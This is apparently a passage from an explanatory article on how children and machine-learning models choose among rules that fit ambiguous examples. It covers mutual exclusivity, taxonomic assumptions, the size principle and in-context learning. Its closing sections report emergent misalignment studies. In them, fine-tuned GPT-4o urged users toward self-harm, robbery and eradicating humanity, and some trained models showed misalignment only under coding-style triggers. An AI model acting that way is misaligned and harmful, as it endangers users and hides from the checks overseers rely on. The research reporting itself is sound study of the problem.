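Choosing by similarity gives a tie. Dividing each number by its column total breaks the tie, whereas dividing by its row total gives "dax" 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for both objects. In the book's column, the share of "dax" is 0.3/1.2 = 0.25, since "book" makes up most of the total. In the whisk's column, it is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The model therefore chooses the whisk, although it has learned nothing about the whisk or the word "dax".

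Gulordava and colleagues tested both methods on transcripts of speech to children, in which each object was just a symbol, and on photographs with captions. In the photographs, dogs served as the unfamiliar objects, and the model never saw a dog paired with a word for it. The table gives the share of new words for which the model chose the unfamiliar object:

| Training loss | Transcripts, by similarity | Transcripts, Bayesian | Photographs, by similarity | Photographs, Bayesian |
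|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects compete for a word | 37% | 80% | 44% | 59% |
| Words compete for an object | 67% | 78% | 54% | 54% |
| Both | 87% | 90% | 80% | 79% |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 45% | 45% |

When only objects competed and the model chose by similarity, it did no better than guessing. Competition between words raised the score, whether it came from the loss or from the Bayesian choice. But with photographs, the model did well only when the loss included both kinds of competition. Gulordava and colleagues explain that the model must also tell the objects apart, which is easy with symbols and harder with pictures.

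The training gave the models some help. New words could appear among the random negative examples, so a model whose loss made words compete had in effect been trained not to use "dax" for a book. The 80% in the first row is more comparable with a child's performance, because the loss there drew only objects at random, and a child could well know that an unfamiliar object isn't called "book". The photographs have a different weakness because the network that processed them had been trained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs.

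### Models that learn from speech and pictures

Some models show the effect even when their negative examples include no new words. In *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias* (2024), Nortje, Oneață and colleagues trained models on spoken words paired with photographs. They then played the models a new word and had them choose between a familiar and an unfamiliar object. The models favoured the unfamiliar object, and did so more strongly when they started from networks already trained on images.

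In *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models*, Oneată, Nortje and colleagues (2025) trained an improved version on 13 familiar words in English, French or Dutch, or in two of these languages, and tested it on 19 new ones. All the negative examples came from the familiar words. The table gives the share of trials in which the model chose the unfamiliar object, where 50% would mean no preference:

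| Test language | That language only | With English | With French | With Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.2% | – | 65.7% | 63.5% |
| French | 67.6% | 66.8% | – | 69.4% |
| Dutch | 67.3% | 63.5% | 65.7% | – |

Training spreads the familiar words and pictures apart, and the new ones end up between them. A new word is therefore usually closer to a new picture than to a familiar one, which produces the children's choice without any assumption about labels or speakers. Training also leaves the new words poorly separated from one another, so a model can pick the unfamiliar object without having learned clearly what the word means.

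The bilingual score is lower in five of the six comparisons, but the differences range from 0.5 to 3.8 points, with standard errors of 0.9 to 2.1. The paper also covers two other model sizes and reports that 9 of 18 comparisons were statistically significant. Its text describes the bias in those nine as stronger in the bilingual models, which contradicts the table and is probably a writing error. An earlier, preliminary study in Nortje's dissertation, *Visually Grounded Speech Models for Low-Resource Languages and Cognitive Modelling* (2024), found a weaker effect in the monolingual model than in multilingual ones.

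Even if the difference is real, it may have a different cause from the one proposed for children. Oneată and colleagues suggest that pictures of familiar objects lie closer together in the bilingual models, so the models confuse familiar objects with new ones more often. This could happen without the models learning that an object can have two names.

Models trained on text alone may not develop mutual exclusivity. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) reports that small language models trained on speech to children did not develop it, and tended to treat a repeated word as referring to the same thing as before. The paper suggests that such models have no objects to attach words to.

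### Asking vision-language models to find the dax

Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025) gave vision-language models a version of the children's test in *MEBench*. They rendered images of furnished rooms containing everyday toys and one of 64 invented objects, and asked, "Where is the dax?" The models answered by marking part of the image. The researchers reassigned the made-up names between runs, so a model could not already know which name went with which object.

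They counted only the cases in which a model had correctly found the known objects. If $p_{\text{new}}$ is the share of these in which it marked the new object as the dax, and $p_{\text{known}}$ the share in which it marked a known one, the score is

$$\text{ME} = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{known}}}{p_{\text{new}} + p_{\text{known}}}$$

A model that always marks the new object gets 1, and one that always marks a known object gets −1. The last row of the table is the expected score of a model that picks one of the objects at random:

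| Model | One known object | Two known objects | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 0.472 | 0.050 | 0.422 |
| F-LMM | 0.263 | −0.286 | 0.549 |
| LISA | 0.025 | −0.421 | 0.446 |
| Sa2VA | −0.035 | −0.477 | 0.442 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.063 | −0.419 | 0.356 |
| OMG-LLaVA | −0.112 | −0.682 | 0.570 |
| Random choice | 0 | −0.333 | 0.333 |

Three of the six models score below zero with one known object, and five score below zero with two known objects. Thai and colleagues conclude that the models have only a weak bias, which declines sharply as scenes become slightly more complex. They attribute the decline to the added difficulty and clutter.

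Much of the decline comes from the scoring. With two known objects, a random choice lands on a known one twice as often as on the new one, which gives a score of −0.333, compared with 0 when there is one known object. A model that chose at random both times would therefore fall by about 0.33, while the average fall across the six models was 0.464. CogVLM kept a clear preference for the new object even though its score fell from 0.472 to 0.050. When the scores are converted back into shares, it marked the new object 2.8 times as often as the known one when there was one known object, and 2.2 times as often as each known object when there were two. Four of the other models fell below random choice or stayed below it, so they favoured known objects.

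The score for Gemini 2.0 Flash means much less. The model gave no box for the new object in nearly 90% of cases, and the formula leaves these out. Its score of −0.063 is therefore based on roughly a tenth of the cases, in which it marked known objects slightly more often than new ones. Subtracting $p_{\text{known}}$ from $p_{\text{new}}$ without dividing by their sum would give about −0.006. Declining to point at a "dax" doesn't show a preference for the familiar object, and could even be a sensible response from a model that doesn't recognise the word.

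Thai and colleagues changed this behaviour by adding a description of where each object was, for example that the fan was to the left of the toma. Their figures imply that, in scenes with one known and two new objects, this raised Gemini's rate of marking the correct object from about 2% to 29%. Gemini could evidently find new objects, but often failed to when the question gave it only an unfamiliar word.

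Even simply listing the scene's contents in the prompt, as a dog, a cat and a dax, raised every model's score. But such a prompt implies that the dax is neither the dog nor the cat, which a child has to work out for herself. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### When one label is too few

Mutual exclusivity misleads a learner whenever a thing has more than one name. A child who knows "dog" and sees a dog and a whisk will probably choose the whisk when she hears "animal" for the first time. Gandhi and Lake point out that children must eventually override the assumption, since a Dalmatian is also a dog and a mammal. They suggest that a good learner would adjust how strongly it applies the assumption based on the data.

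The Bayesian choice can go wrong even after the learner has discovered that dogs are animals. For example, if "dog" replaces "book" and "animal" replaces "dax" in the two-by-two table, training might raise the similarity between "animal" and the dog from 0.3 to 0.9. The share of "animal" for the dog is then 0.9/1.8 = 0.5, because "dog" fits equally well. Its share for the whisk is still 0.75, so the model still chooses the whisk. It will choose the dog only when the similarity between "animal" and the whisk falls below 0.1. Training on negative examples can lower it that far, and in Gulordava and colleagues' experiments with photographs, the Bayesian method was no less accurate than similarity on familiar words.

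Children seem to use the speaker to decide when an object can have more than one name. In *Flexible Use of Mutual Exclusivity*, Kalashnikova, Mattock and Monaghan (2016) found that children could accept two names for one object when they saw the people who used the names, but not when they only heard recordings.

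## Whole objects, kinds and how widely a word applies

A dalmatian is also a dog and an animal, and it has a tail, a coat and spots. A child who hears "fep" as a dalmatian runs past could take the word to mean any of these. Two of the restrictions Markman proposed narrow the choice. The whole-object assumption rules out the tail and the coat, and the taxonomic assumption rules out groups such as spotted things, or dogs together with their bones. The word could still mean dalmatian, dog or animal, because each is a kind of whole object.

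### Objects and their parts

Pointing cannot distinguish Quine's rabbit from its attached parts, but an experimenter can name an unfamiliar object that has a conspicuous part and then test whether a child thinks the word means the object or the part. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) cites Markman and Wachtel's 1988 finding that three-year-olds took the word to mean the whole object.

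Other evidence can override the whole-object assumption, and so can mutual exclusivity when the object already has a name. In a 1978 experiment by Carey and Bartlett, also described by Xu and Tenenbaum, an adult pointed to two trays, one blue and one olive green, and asked children for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many of the children worked out that "chromium" meant the olive colour, and about half remembered the pairing some five weeks later. The contrast with "blue" and the position of "chromium" before "tray" both suggested a property. A clean test of the whole-object assumption therefore needs an object without a known name and a sentence without such hints.

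Machine-learning tests of word learning don't always isolate what a model assumes a new word means by default. *MEWL* (2023), a benchmark for learning words from a few pictures, has separate tasks for words that name shapes, colours and objects, where an "object" is a particular combination of size, colour, material and shape. A high score on the object task would show that a model can learn such a word when the examples require it. To find out what the model assumes, an experimenter would have to give it an example that fits several of these meanings and then test it on a conflict item.

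Tür and colleagues' altered objects give indirect evidence of what models take a made-up word to name. Most of their models hardly reacted when an object changed colour, so they probably didn't take the word to name a colour. They reacted more when the object lost parts, but a model could do this whether it took the word to name the whole object or one of those parts. Models that answer by marking the image would allow a more direct test. After one example of a named object with a large handle, such a model could mark either the handle or the whole object in a new picture.

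### A dog with a cat or with a bone

Markman and Hutchinson tested the taxonomic assumption in 1984 with sets of three pictures, such as a dog, a cat and a bone. The cat is the *taxonomic* match, because it is the same kind of thing as the dog, and the bone is the *thematic* match, because dogs and bones occur together. Children tended to choose the taxonomic match when the experimenter gave the dog a new name and asked for another thing with that name. They chose the thematic match more often when the experimenter asked for a match without using a new word.

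The choices were the same in both conditions, so the word must have changed the answers. Young children are evidently willing to group a dog with its bone, but they don't expect the two to share a name. So the taxonomic assumption is a belief about words, like the toddlers' belief that things with the same name have the same shape.

Researchers have tested image networks on similar sets of pictures, but without giving the networks a word. *Can Deep Neural Networks Match the Related Objects?* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2018) used 400 sets from a psychology database, each with an object, a related object and an unrelated one. A network was correct if its internal activity for the first object was more similar to its activity for the related object than to its activity for the unrelated one. The best of 14 networks trained on ImageNet was correct 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

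A much expanded later version of the study separates taxonomic from thematic pairs and tests 20 models. The unrelated object resembles the first in colour or shape, which can mislead a network that goes by appearance. This version also adds 1,000 sets made from ImageNet photographs. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the models:

| Model | Psychology database, taxonomic | Psychology database, thematic | ImageNet photographs, taxonomic | ImageNet photographs, thematic |
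|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on category labels | 52% | 44% | 57% | 55% |
| DINOv1 ViT-B/16, trained on images alone | 62% | 37% | 68% | 63% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14, trained on images alone | 80% | 69% | 65% | 61% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on images with captions | 91% | 78% | 74% | 82% |

All 20 models did better on taxonomic than on thematic pairs from the psychology database. On the ImageNet photographs, 15 of them did, but four of the seven CLIP models did better on thematic pairs. The researchers suspect that this reversal comes from how they built the ImageNet set. Two language models proposed the pairs, and this may have favoured conventional associations of the sort found in captions. Another possible reason is that the psychology database shows each object alone, whereas an ordinary photograph of drumsticks may well include a drum.

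These figures don't show that the models prefer taxonomic matches, because the networks never have to choose between a taxonomic match and a thematic one. Suppose a network rates the similarity of a dog to a cat at 0.6, to a bone at 0.7 and to an unrelated object at 0.3. It would correctly choose both the cat and the bone over the unrelated object, but it would still choose the bone over the cat. Taxonomic pairs may also look more alike. The networks receive no word, so the closest comparison is with the children who heard no new name, and those children chose thematic matches more often.

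*Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) tests whether small language models represent a word such as "dog" as closer to a word from the same category, such as "cat", than to a thematically linked word. The paper notes that models which learn from the contexts of words often fail to make this distinction. About 30 words have a suitable thematically linked word for this comparison. All of them are familiar words, so the test measures how a model has organised its vocabulary, not what meaning it would assign to a new word.

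### Recognising birds without the label "bird"

A model that combines images with language could get its knowledge of kinds from either. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues, 2026) separated the two sources by connecting an image network trained without text to a language model trained without images. The researchers kept the weights of both fixed and trained only a small network that converts the image network's output into input for the language model.

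The training questions took the form "Is there a crow in this image?" The pictures covered 1,216 specific categories, such as crows and koalas, which belong to 53 broader ones, such as birds and animals. In the strictest condition, no training question used any of the broader words. The researchers then showed the model new pictures of crows and other things and asked whether each one showed a bird.

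Their measure was macro F1. For each answer, "yes" or "no", F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how many of the cases requiring that answer it finds. Macro F1 is the average for the two answers. A perfect model gets 100 and coin tosses get about 50 or slightly less. The largest language model they used, Qwen3-8B, had these scores on the withheld words:

| Labels in training | Macro F1 |
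|---|---|
| Correct | 78.4 |
| Shuffled within a broad category ("crow" for penguins) | 79.8 |
| Shuffled across broad categories ("crow" for kayaks) | 50.0 |
| No training: always giving the more common answer | 39.2 |

The score of 78.4 must depend on the language model's knowledge that crows are birds, because nothing else in the system had connected the word "bird" with crows. In the same test with smaller models, replacing the language model's learned representations with random ones brought performance close to chance.

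Knowing that crows are birds wasn't enough. The model's score fell to the level of guessing when the pictures labelled as birds had nothing visual in common. If it had only been applying this rule, it would have reported a bird whenever it had learned to call something a crow, even if the thing was a kayak. Across the 53 broad categories, the researchers also found that performance depended on how similar a category's pictures were. They detected no effect of how well the language model knew the category from text.

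Xu and colleagues then exchanged the labels of whole categories, so that pictures of school supplies carried the names of birds. The pictures within each group still looked alike. The model scored 51.5 on withheld words, compared with 57.5 on the same data without the exchange, and the difference was not statistically significant. They count both scores as above chance because always giving the more common answer would score 34.7. But guessing by coin toss would score about 50, so the 51.5 is weak evidence that the model generalised at all.

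The language model had also already learned the word "bird". The study shows that a category learned from text can extend to pictures, as long as the pictures form a natural group. If the word were a new one, such as "fep", and the only example were a crow, the model would have to infer whether "fep" meant crow, bird or animal.

### The size principle

Xu and Tenenbaum propose that people work out how widely a word applies by paying attention to which examples they happen to get. If "fep" meant any dog, three feps in a row would probably not all be dalmatians. Xu and Tenenbaum call three dalmatians in a row a suspicious coincidence, and it favours the narrower meaning, "dalmatian".

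To make this precise, they assume that the examples of a word are random draws from the things the word names. If concept $h$ covers $\text{size}(h)$ things, each of them has a chance of 1/size of being the example. The probability of a particular set $X$ of $n$ examples, all of which fit $h$, is therefore

$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^n$$

and it is zero if any example doesn't fit. This is the *size principle*. The learner multiplies this probability by the concept's prior, its plausibility before any examples, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

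Suppose there are 10 dalmatians, 100 dogs and 1,000 animals, and the learner initially thinks a new word is most likely to mean "dog". After one dalmatian, the products are 0.1/10 = 0.01 for dalmatians, 0.8/100 = 0.008 for dogs and 0.1/1000 = 0.0001 for animals. Dividing each by their total, 0.0181, gives the fourth column:

| Meaning of "fep" | Size | Prior | After one dalmatian | After three dalmatians |
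|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.992 |
| Dog | 100 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.008 |
| Animal | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

To decide whether a terrier is a fep, the learner adds up the probabilities of the meanings that include terriers. The total is about 0.45 after one dalmatian and 0.008 after three. Each further dalmatian multiplies the odds of "dalmatian" over "dog" by ten, even though it rules out no meanings that were still possible after the first.

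This differs from the earlier result that ambiguous examples leave the odds between two candidate concepts unchanged, because it depends on how the learner thinks the examples were chosen. If she thought someone had picked three animals without regard to the word and then told her that all three were feps, the concepts' sizes would not matter, and her probabilities would stay at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 however many dalmatians she saw.

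The prior is also necessary. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who considered every possible set of objects equally plausible would always favour the set containing only the examples, because it is the smallest set that fits them, and would never extend the word to anything new.

### What adults and children did

Xu and Tenenbaum tested 22 students with photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. The students saw one or three examples of a new word and then picked out other things it applied to from 24 pictures. Children of three and four did a similar task with toys, helping a puppet who spoke another language. In the second experiment with children, the experimenter held up ten of the toys one by one and asked whether each was a fep. The table gives the share of items accepted, using the animals as labels for all three domains:

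| Examples | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dogs of the same breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three dogs of different breeds | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Both groups narrowed the word sharply after three examples of the same breed. In the second children's experiment, the experimenter named the single example three times, so the children heard the word equally often in both conditions. The narrowing must therefore have depended on the number of objects rather than the number of times the children heard the word. Xu and Tenenbaum argue that this is hard to explain if learners only track which features go with which word. Both "dog" and "dalmatian" features accompany the word every time, whether the experimenter names one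 dalmatian three times or three dalmatians once each.

After one example, children extended the word to other dogs much less often than adults did. The high prior on "dog" in the worked example may therefore fit adults better than children. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that people learn this preference for "dog" from experience with how speakers use words.

All the categories were fairly familiar, so some participants might have translated "fep" into a word they knew. Xu and Tenenbaum think this unlikely for the children, because an earlier study found that only about half of four-year-olds knew the word "animal". They also leave open whether the children had a hierarchy of kinds in mind or simply accepted things within a narrower or wider range of appearance, either of which would produce the same narrowing after three dalmatians.

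### Examples shown one after another

Under the size principle, the timing of the examples makes no difference. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning words in space and time*, suspected that the narrowing depended on attention and memory, so timing should matter. They showed people the examples either together or one after another. When the examples came one after another, the narrowing disappeared or even reversed, with people extending the word more widely after three similar examples than after one. One possible reason is that details such as spots are easier to notice when three dalmatians are in view together.

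Two sets of experiments cast doubt on the role of timing. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) tested 511 people online, each in only one condition, so that answers could not carry over between conditions. People narrowed the word's meaning whether the examples appeared together or in sequence, and even when the three examples were identical. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still suspicious*, ran 12 studies that varied several features on which the earlier experiments differed. They reproduced both the original effect and Spencer and colleagues' contrary result, but concluded that timing did not explain the difference.

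Some other feature of the experiments must then have caused the reversal. The order of the trials could plausibly have done so, since Xu and Tenenbaum's adults always did the one-example trials first, and someone who has just seen single examples may read more into being given three. Jenkins and colleagues (2021), in a paper also called *Learning words in space and time*, still treat timing as the cause, and present a model of attention and memory that reproduces both the narrowing and its reversal.

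The narrowing seems well established, since three separate groups have found it. It is less clear that people narrow by calculating how surprising the examples would be, because an explanation based on attention predicts the same result when all the examples are in view.

### Whether networks narrow a word

In 2013, Jia and colleagues combined the size principle with image classifiers. The classifiers estimated which ImageNet categories a few example photographs belonged to, and a Bayesian model used these estimates to decide how broad a category the new word named. The system could narrow a word's meaning after several similar examples, but only because its designers had built in the size principle.

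Ordinary classifier training has no equivalent. As with the red cubes, another dalmatian labelled "fep" favours neither a network that calls only dalmatians feps nor one that calls everything a fep. In practice, a classifier also trains on other labels, and if some poodles are labelled "wug", it learns that poodles aren't feps. It then narrows "fep" because of the poodles, not because all the feps it saw were dalmatians. Training this way also makes it harder to learn that one thing can have two labels, since every picture labelled "dog" counts as evidence against "animal".

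A language model that learns from examples in its prompt might behave more like a person, because people wrote most of its training text and they usually choose examples to suit what they mean. Allen and colleagues' varied examples don't test this, because cubes in several colours rule out "red thing" directly. To test the size principle, a researcher could ask the model whether a terrier is a fep after the prompt labels one dalmatian a fep, and again after it labels three different dalmatians. The test would also need a condition in which the prompt labels the same dalmatian three times, as in Xu and Tenenbaum's second experiment with children, to check that the model isn't just reacting to repetition.

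## Language models given examples that fit two rules

To test whether a language model narrows the meaning of "fep" after seeing three dalmatians labelled with the word, researchers would put the labelled examples in a prompt. Si and colleagues used similar prompts to find out which of two rules a model prefers, such as sentiment or topic in the film and restaurant reviews described earlier.

They ran their experiments in January 2023 on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, both now several generations old. OpenAI had trained the base model, davinci, only to continue text, and had trained text-davinci-002 further to follow instructions. The table gives the preference score for the label that normally goes with each dataset, averaged over three random choices of the 16 examples. The test set has 1,200 conflict items. "Entailment" means that one sentence follows from another.

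| Usual label | Rival feature | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Topic (film or restaurant) | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Sentiment | Length of the review | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Sentiment | Final punctuation mark | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Entailment | Genre of the text | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| Entailment | Words shared by the two sentences | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Correct answer (yes or no) | Words shared by question and passage | 41.1% | 71.3% |
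| Toxicity of a comment | Average of several features | 45.8% | 45.9% |

On reviews, both models usually followed sentiment, although the base model split almost evenly between sentiment and topic. On pairs of sentences, the base model tended to follow the rival features, while the instruction-tuned model tended to follow meaning. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have included similar tasks.

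The base model may have ignored entailment because it couldn't judge whether entailment was present. In one version of the prompt, the researchers changed half of the examples so that the rival feature no longer predicted the label but entailment still did. The base model then averaged 53% for entailment, about what guessing would give. Its low scores in the table are therefore weak evidence that it preferred genre or shared words to a rule it could have used equally well.

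### Redirecting the choice

A user may want the rule that the model doesn't prefer. Si and colleagues tried four ways of changing the prompt to favour the rival feature:

- an instruction that named the feature
- a stock explanation after each example, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark"
- label words that hinted at the feature, such as "short" and "long" instead of 1 and 0
- disambiguating examples, which replaced half of the ambiguous ones and fitted only the intended rule

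The instruction-tuned model's average score for the rival feature across all the datasets was 30.5% with the original prompt. An instruction raised it by 24.2 points, explanations by 33.8, label words by 24.4 and disambiguating examples by 21.1. The base model started at 46.9%; disambiguating examples raised its score by 18.6 points, while instructions lowered it by 2.4.

These averages conceal large differences between features. The next table gives the instruction-tuned model's scores for four features that competed with sentiment:

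| Intended feature | Original prompt | Disambiguating examples | Instruction | Explanations | Label words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 7.6% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 73.6% | 99.5% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% | 12.8% |
| Length | 1.4% | 23.9% | 18.9% | 57.4% | 72.3% |
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | 2.0% | 15.6% | 49.5% | 3.4% |

Eight disambiguating examples were enough to switch the model from sentiment to topic, but had almost no effect when the intended feature was punctuation. Explanations raised the punctuation score to 49.5%, which is no better than guessing.

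A short calculation shows how a strong preference can survive eight counterexamples. If the learner took every label to be correct, a single negative review with the same label as the positive ones would rule out sentiment. Suppose instead that it expects a share $\varepsilon$ of labels to be wrong, and that $k$ examples fit punctuation but contradict sentiment. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{sentiment} \mid D)}{P(\text{punctuation} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{sentiment})}{P(\text{punctuation})} \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^k$$

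where $D$ is the set of examples in the prompt. The ambiguous examples cancel out, as they did in the section on learning theory. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, each counterexample divides the odds by 3, and eight of them divide the odds by $3^8 = 6561$. A learner that began at 10 to 1 in favour of sentiment would end up giving it a probability of about 0.2%. One that began at 100,000 to 1 would still favour sentiment by 15 to 1, a probability of 94%.

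These two learners would be hard to tell apart using only ambiguous examples. Si and colleagues had the models give whichever label was more likely, so odds of 10 to 1 and 100,000 to 1 could both produce a score near 100%. The preference score shows which rule a learner favours, but measuring how strongly the learner favours it requires counterexamples.

The punctuation result could also arise if the model often failed to detect the final punctuation mark. Each counterexample would then have much less effect, and even a mild preference for sentiment would survive. Si and colleagues suspect that some features, such as shared words, are harder for models to recognise. Testing the model on neutral reviews that differ only in their punctuation would help to distinguish a strong preference for sentiment from a failure to detect the punctuation.

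Si and colleagues suggest that the preferences may arise because a model uses the examples partly to recognise a task it has already learned, without working out the rule from scratch. Sorting reviews by sentiment, for example, is a much more common task than sorting them by their last punctuation mark. They did not establish where the preferences came from.

### Training a model to use disambiguating examples

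Sentences with two features, neither of which stands out more than the other, avoid some of this difficulty. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) generated sentences from templates, such as "The duck is in the canyon". The label for this sentence, X or Y, could depend on whether the subject is an animal or whether the location is outdoors. They used six features, arranged in three pairs.

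In one experiment, people and models saw two sentences whose labels fitted either of two features, then labelled a third sentence. When an instruction named the feature that determined the label, people made no mistakes on five of the six features, and the best instruction-tuned models came close. When the prompt did not name the feature, people and many of the models were right about half the time. Even then, people got every item right when the label depended on negation, as in "may not be in the film studio", which Tamkin and colleagues attribute to an inductive bias that the models lacked.

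In another experiment, participants labelled 20 sentences and saw the correct label after each. An ideal learner would guess until the examples ruled out one of the features, and make no mistakes after that. Text-davinci-002 did better than the human participants, who were recruited online and may have got tired, but neither matched the ideal learner.

The base model did much worse than text-davinci-002, so Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned it on 272 prompts in which either of two features could explain the labels until later examples showed which one did. When tested on two features that had not appeared in the fine-tuning, the model caught up with text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not improve it. The model fine-tuned on ambiguous prompts had evidently learned to use disambiguating examples,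 and not just to recognise particular features.

### Insecure code without a warning

Even thousands of fine-tuning examples can leave the rule ambiguous. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reproduces one of these examples, in which the user wants a script that fetches alerts only from approved web addresses. The code in the answer checks only how an address begins, so an attacker could get past the check by adding to the end of an approved address.

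Two of the candidate concepts are "write insecure code when asked for code" and "be harmful in general". They agree on all 6,000 examples, and any question unrelated to code is a conflict item. GPT-4o might be expected to learn the narrower concept, because it already gave harmless answers to other questions and could have continued to.

But the fine-tuned model sometimes followed the broad rule. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the system.

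Training on data other than code can also produce the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI and also fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad advice about cars gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Every set of bad advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code did. Wang and colleagues also report that in experiments by Turner and colleagues, models with as few as 14 billion weights reached a misalignment rate of 40%.

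Betley and colleagues included a control in which the user asks for insecure code for educational purposes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. The flaws in the code are therefore not enough on their own to cause broad misalignment. In the educational version, the rule "give users what they ask for" also fits every example, and the model already followed that rule before fine-tuning.

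The control does not completely remove the effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the educational version write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original. When the prompt began with "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", they also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions a small fraction of the time, while the original model gave none. The educational setting had come to trigger at least some of the broad behaviour.

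If the training data also includes harmless answers to ordinary questions, it contradicts the rule "be harmful in general" but still fits a rule such as "be harmful whenever the prompt looks like programming". *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. The experimenters asked these models ordinary questions, first plainly and then inside a template for a web application or as blanks to fill in a Python program. They concluded that common remedies can hide misalignment so that it appears only in response to such triggers. A model can therefore pass the usual test and still have learned a rule much broader than "write insecure code".

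### Why the broad rule might be easier to learn

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to characters that a model learns from its original training text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once, and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they named "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

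On this account, fine-tuning strengthens such a character because that makes the insecure code more probable, and the character's other behaviour becomes more probable too. The original text presumably contains many villains and far fewer assistants who are kind to everyone but sabotage their software.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for likely sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the explanation, but to show that such stories are necessary, they would have to train a model without them.

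A more mechanical explanation concerns how little a network has to change. Many of these experiments use LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In its smallest form, a layer that turned an input $x$ into $Wx$ now produces

$$Wx + b\,(a^\top x)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are lists of trained numbers. The list $b$ determines the direction in which the output changes, and the number $a^\top x$ determines how strongly a given prompt triggers the change. Training on insecure code rewards a large value for coding requests. A narrow rule also needs a value near zero for everything else, but no training example penalises a large one there. Suppose coding requests give a value of 1 and a question about boredom gives 0.6, because both are requests from a user. The answer about boredom then receives 60% of the push towards harm. Wang and colleagues report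 that Turner's group produced the effect with an addition of this size to a single weight matrix.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues that found the broad solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. Both solutions fit the examples, so this difference, if real, is an inductive bias of the training process.

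Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning rate schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps changes during training. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules, then looked for a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but gave better-aligned answers. With 200 or more test questions, the largest such gain in alignment was between about 1.5 and 4 points on a 100-point scale. In general, the better a model fitted the harmful examples, the more misaligned it became. But the search covered only one model and one dataset, and none of the schedules directly rewarded a narrow solution.

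They also examined why some questions get worse answers than others. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much the model's internal activity on each test question overlapped with its activity on the training questions. When the overlap was greater, fine-tuning changed the activity on the test question in ways more similar to the changes on the training questions, as the LoRA example would suggest. In a middle layer, at the last word or symbol of the prompt, overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in this similarity, compared with about 3% for a random control. In the final layer, it accounted for only 26%. These figures do not directly measure how harmful the answers were.

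The model's earlier training also seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models' answers to common user questions with the answers the same models gave before any instruction tuning. The scores for individual questions had a modest average correlation of 0.30, equivalent to about 9% of the variation.

### A broad rule, or lost safety training

Fine-tuning might also cause misalignment by overwriting the model's safety training, without teaching it to be harmful. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this when they trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-rated ones also caused some, even though good chemistry answers wouldn't teach a model to be harmful. Wang and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned, and slightly incoherent, after a few steps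 of training on harmless human-written text.

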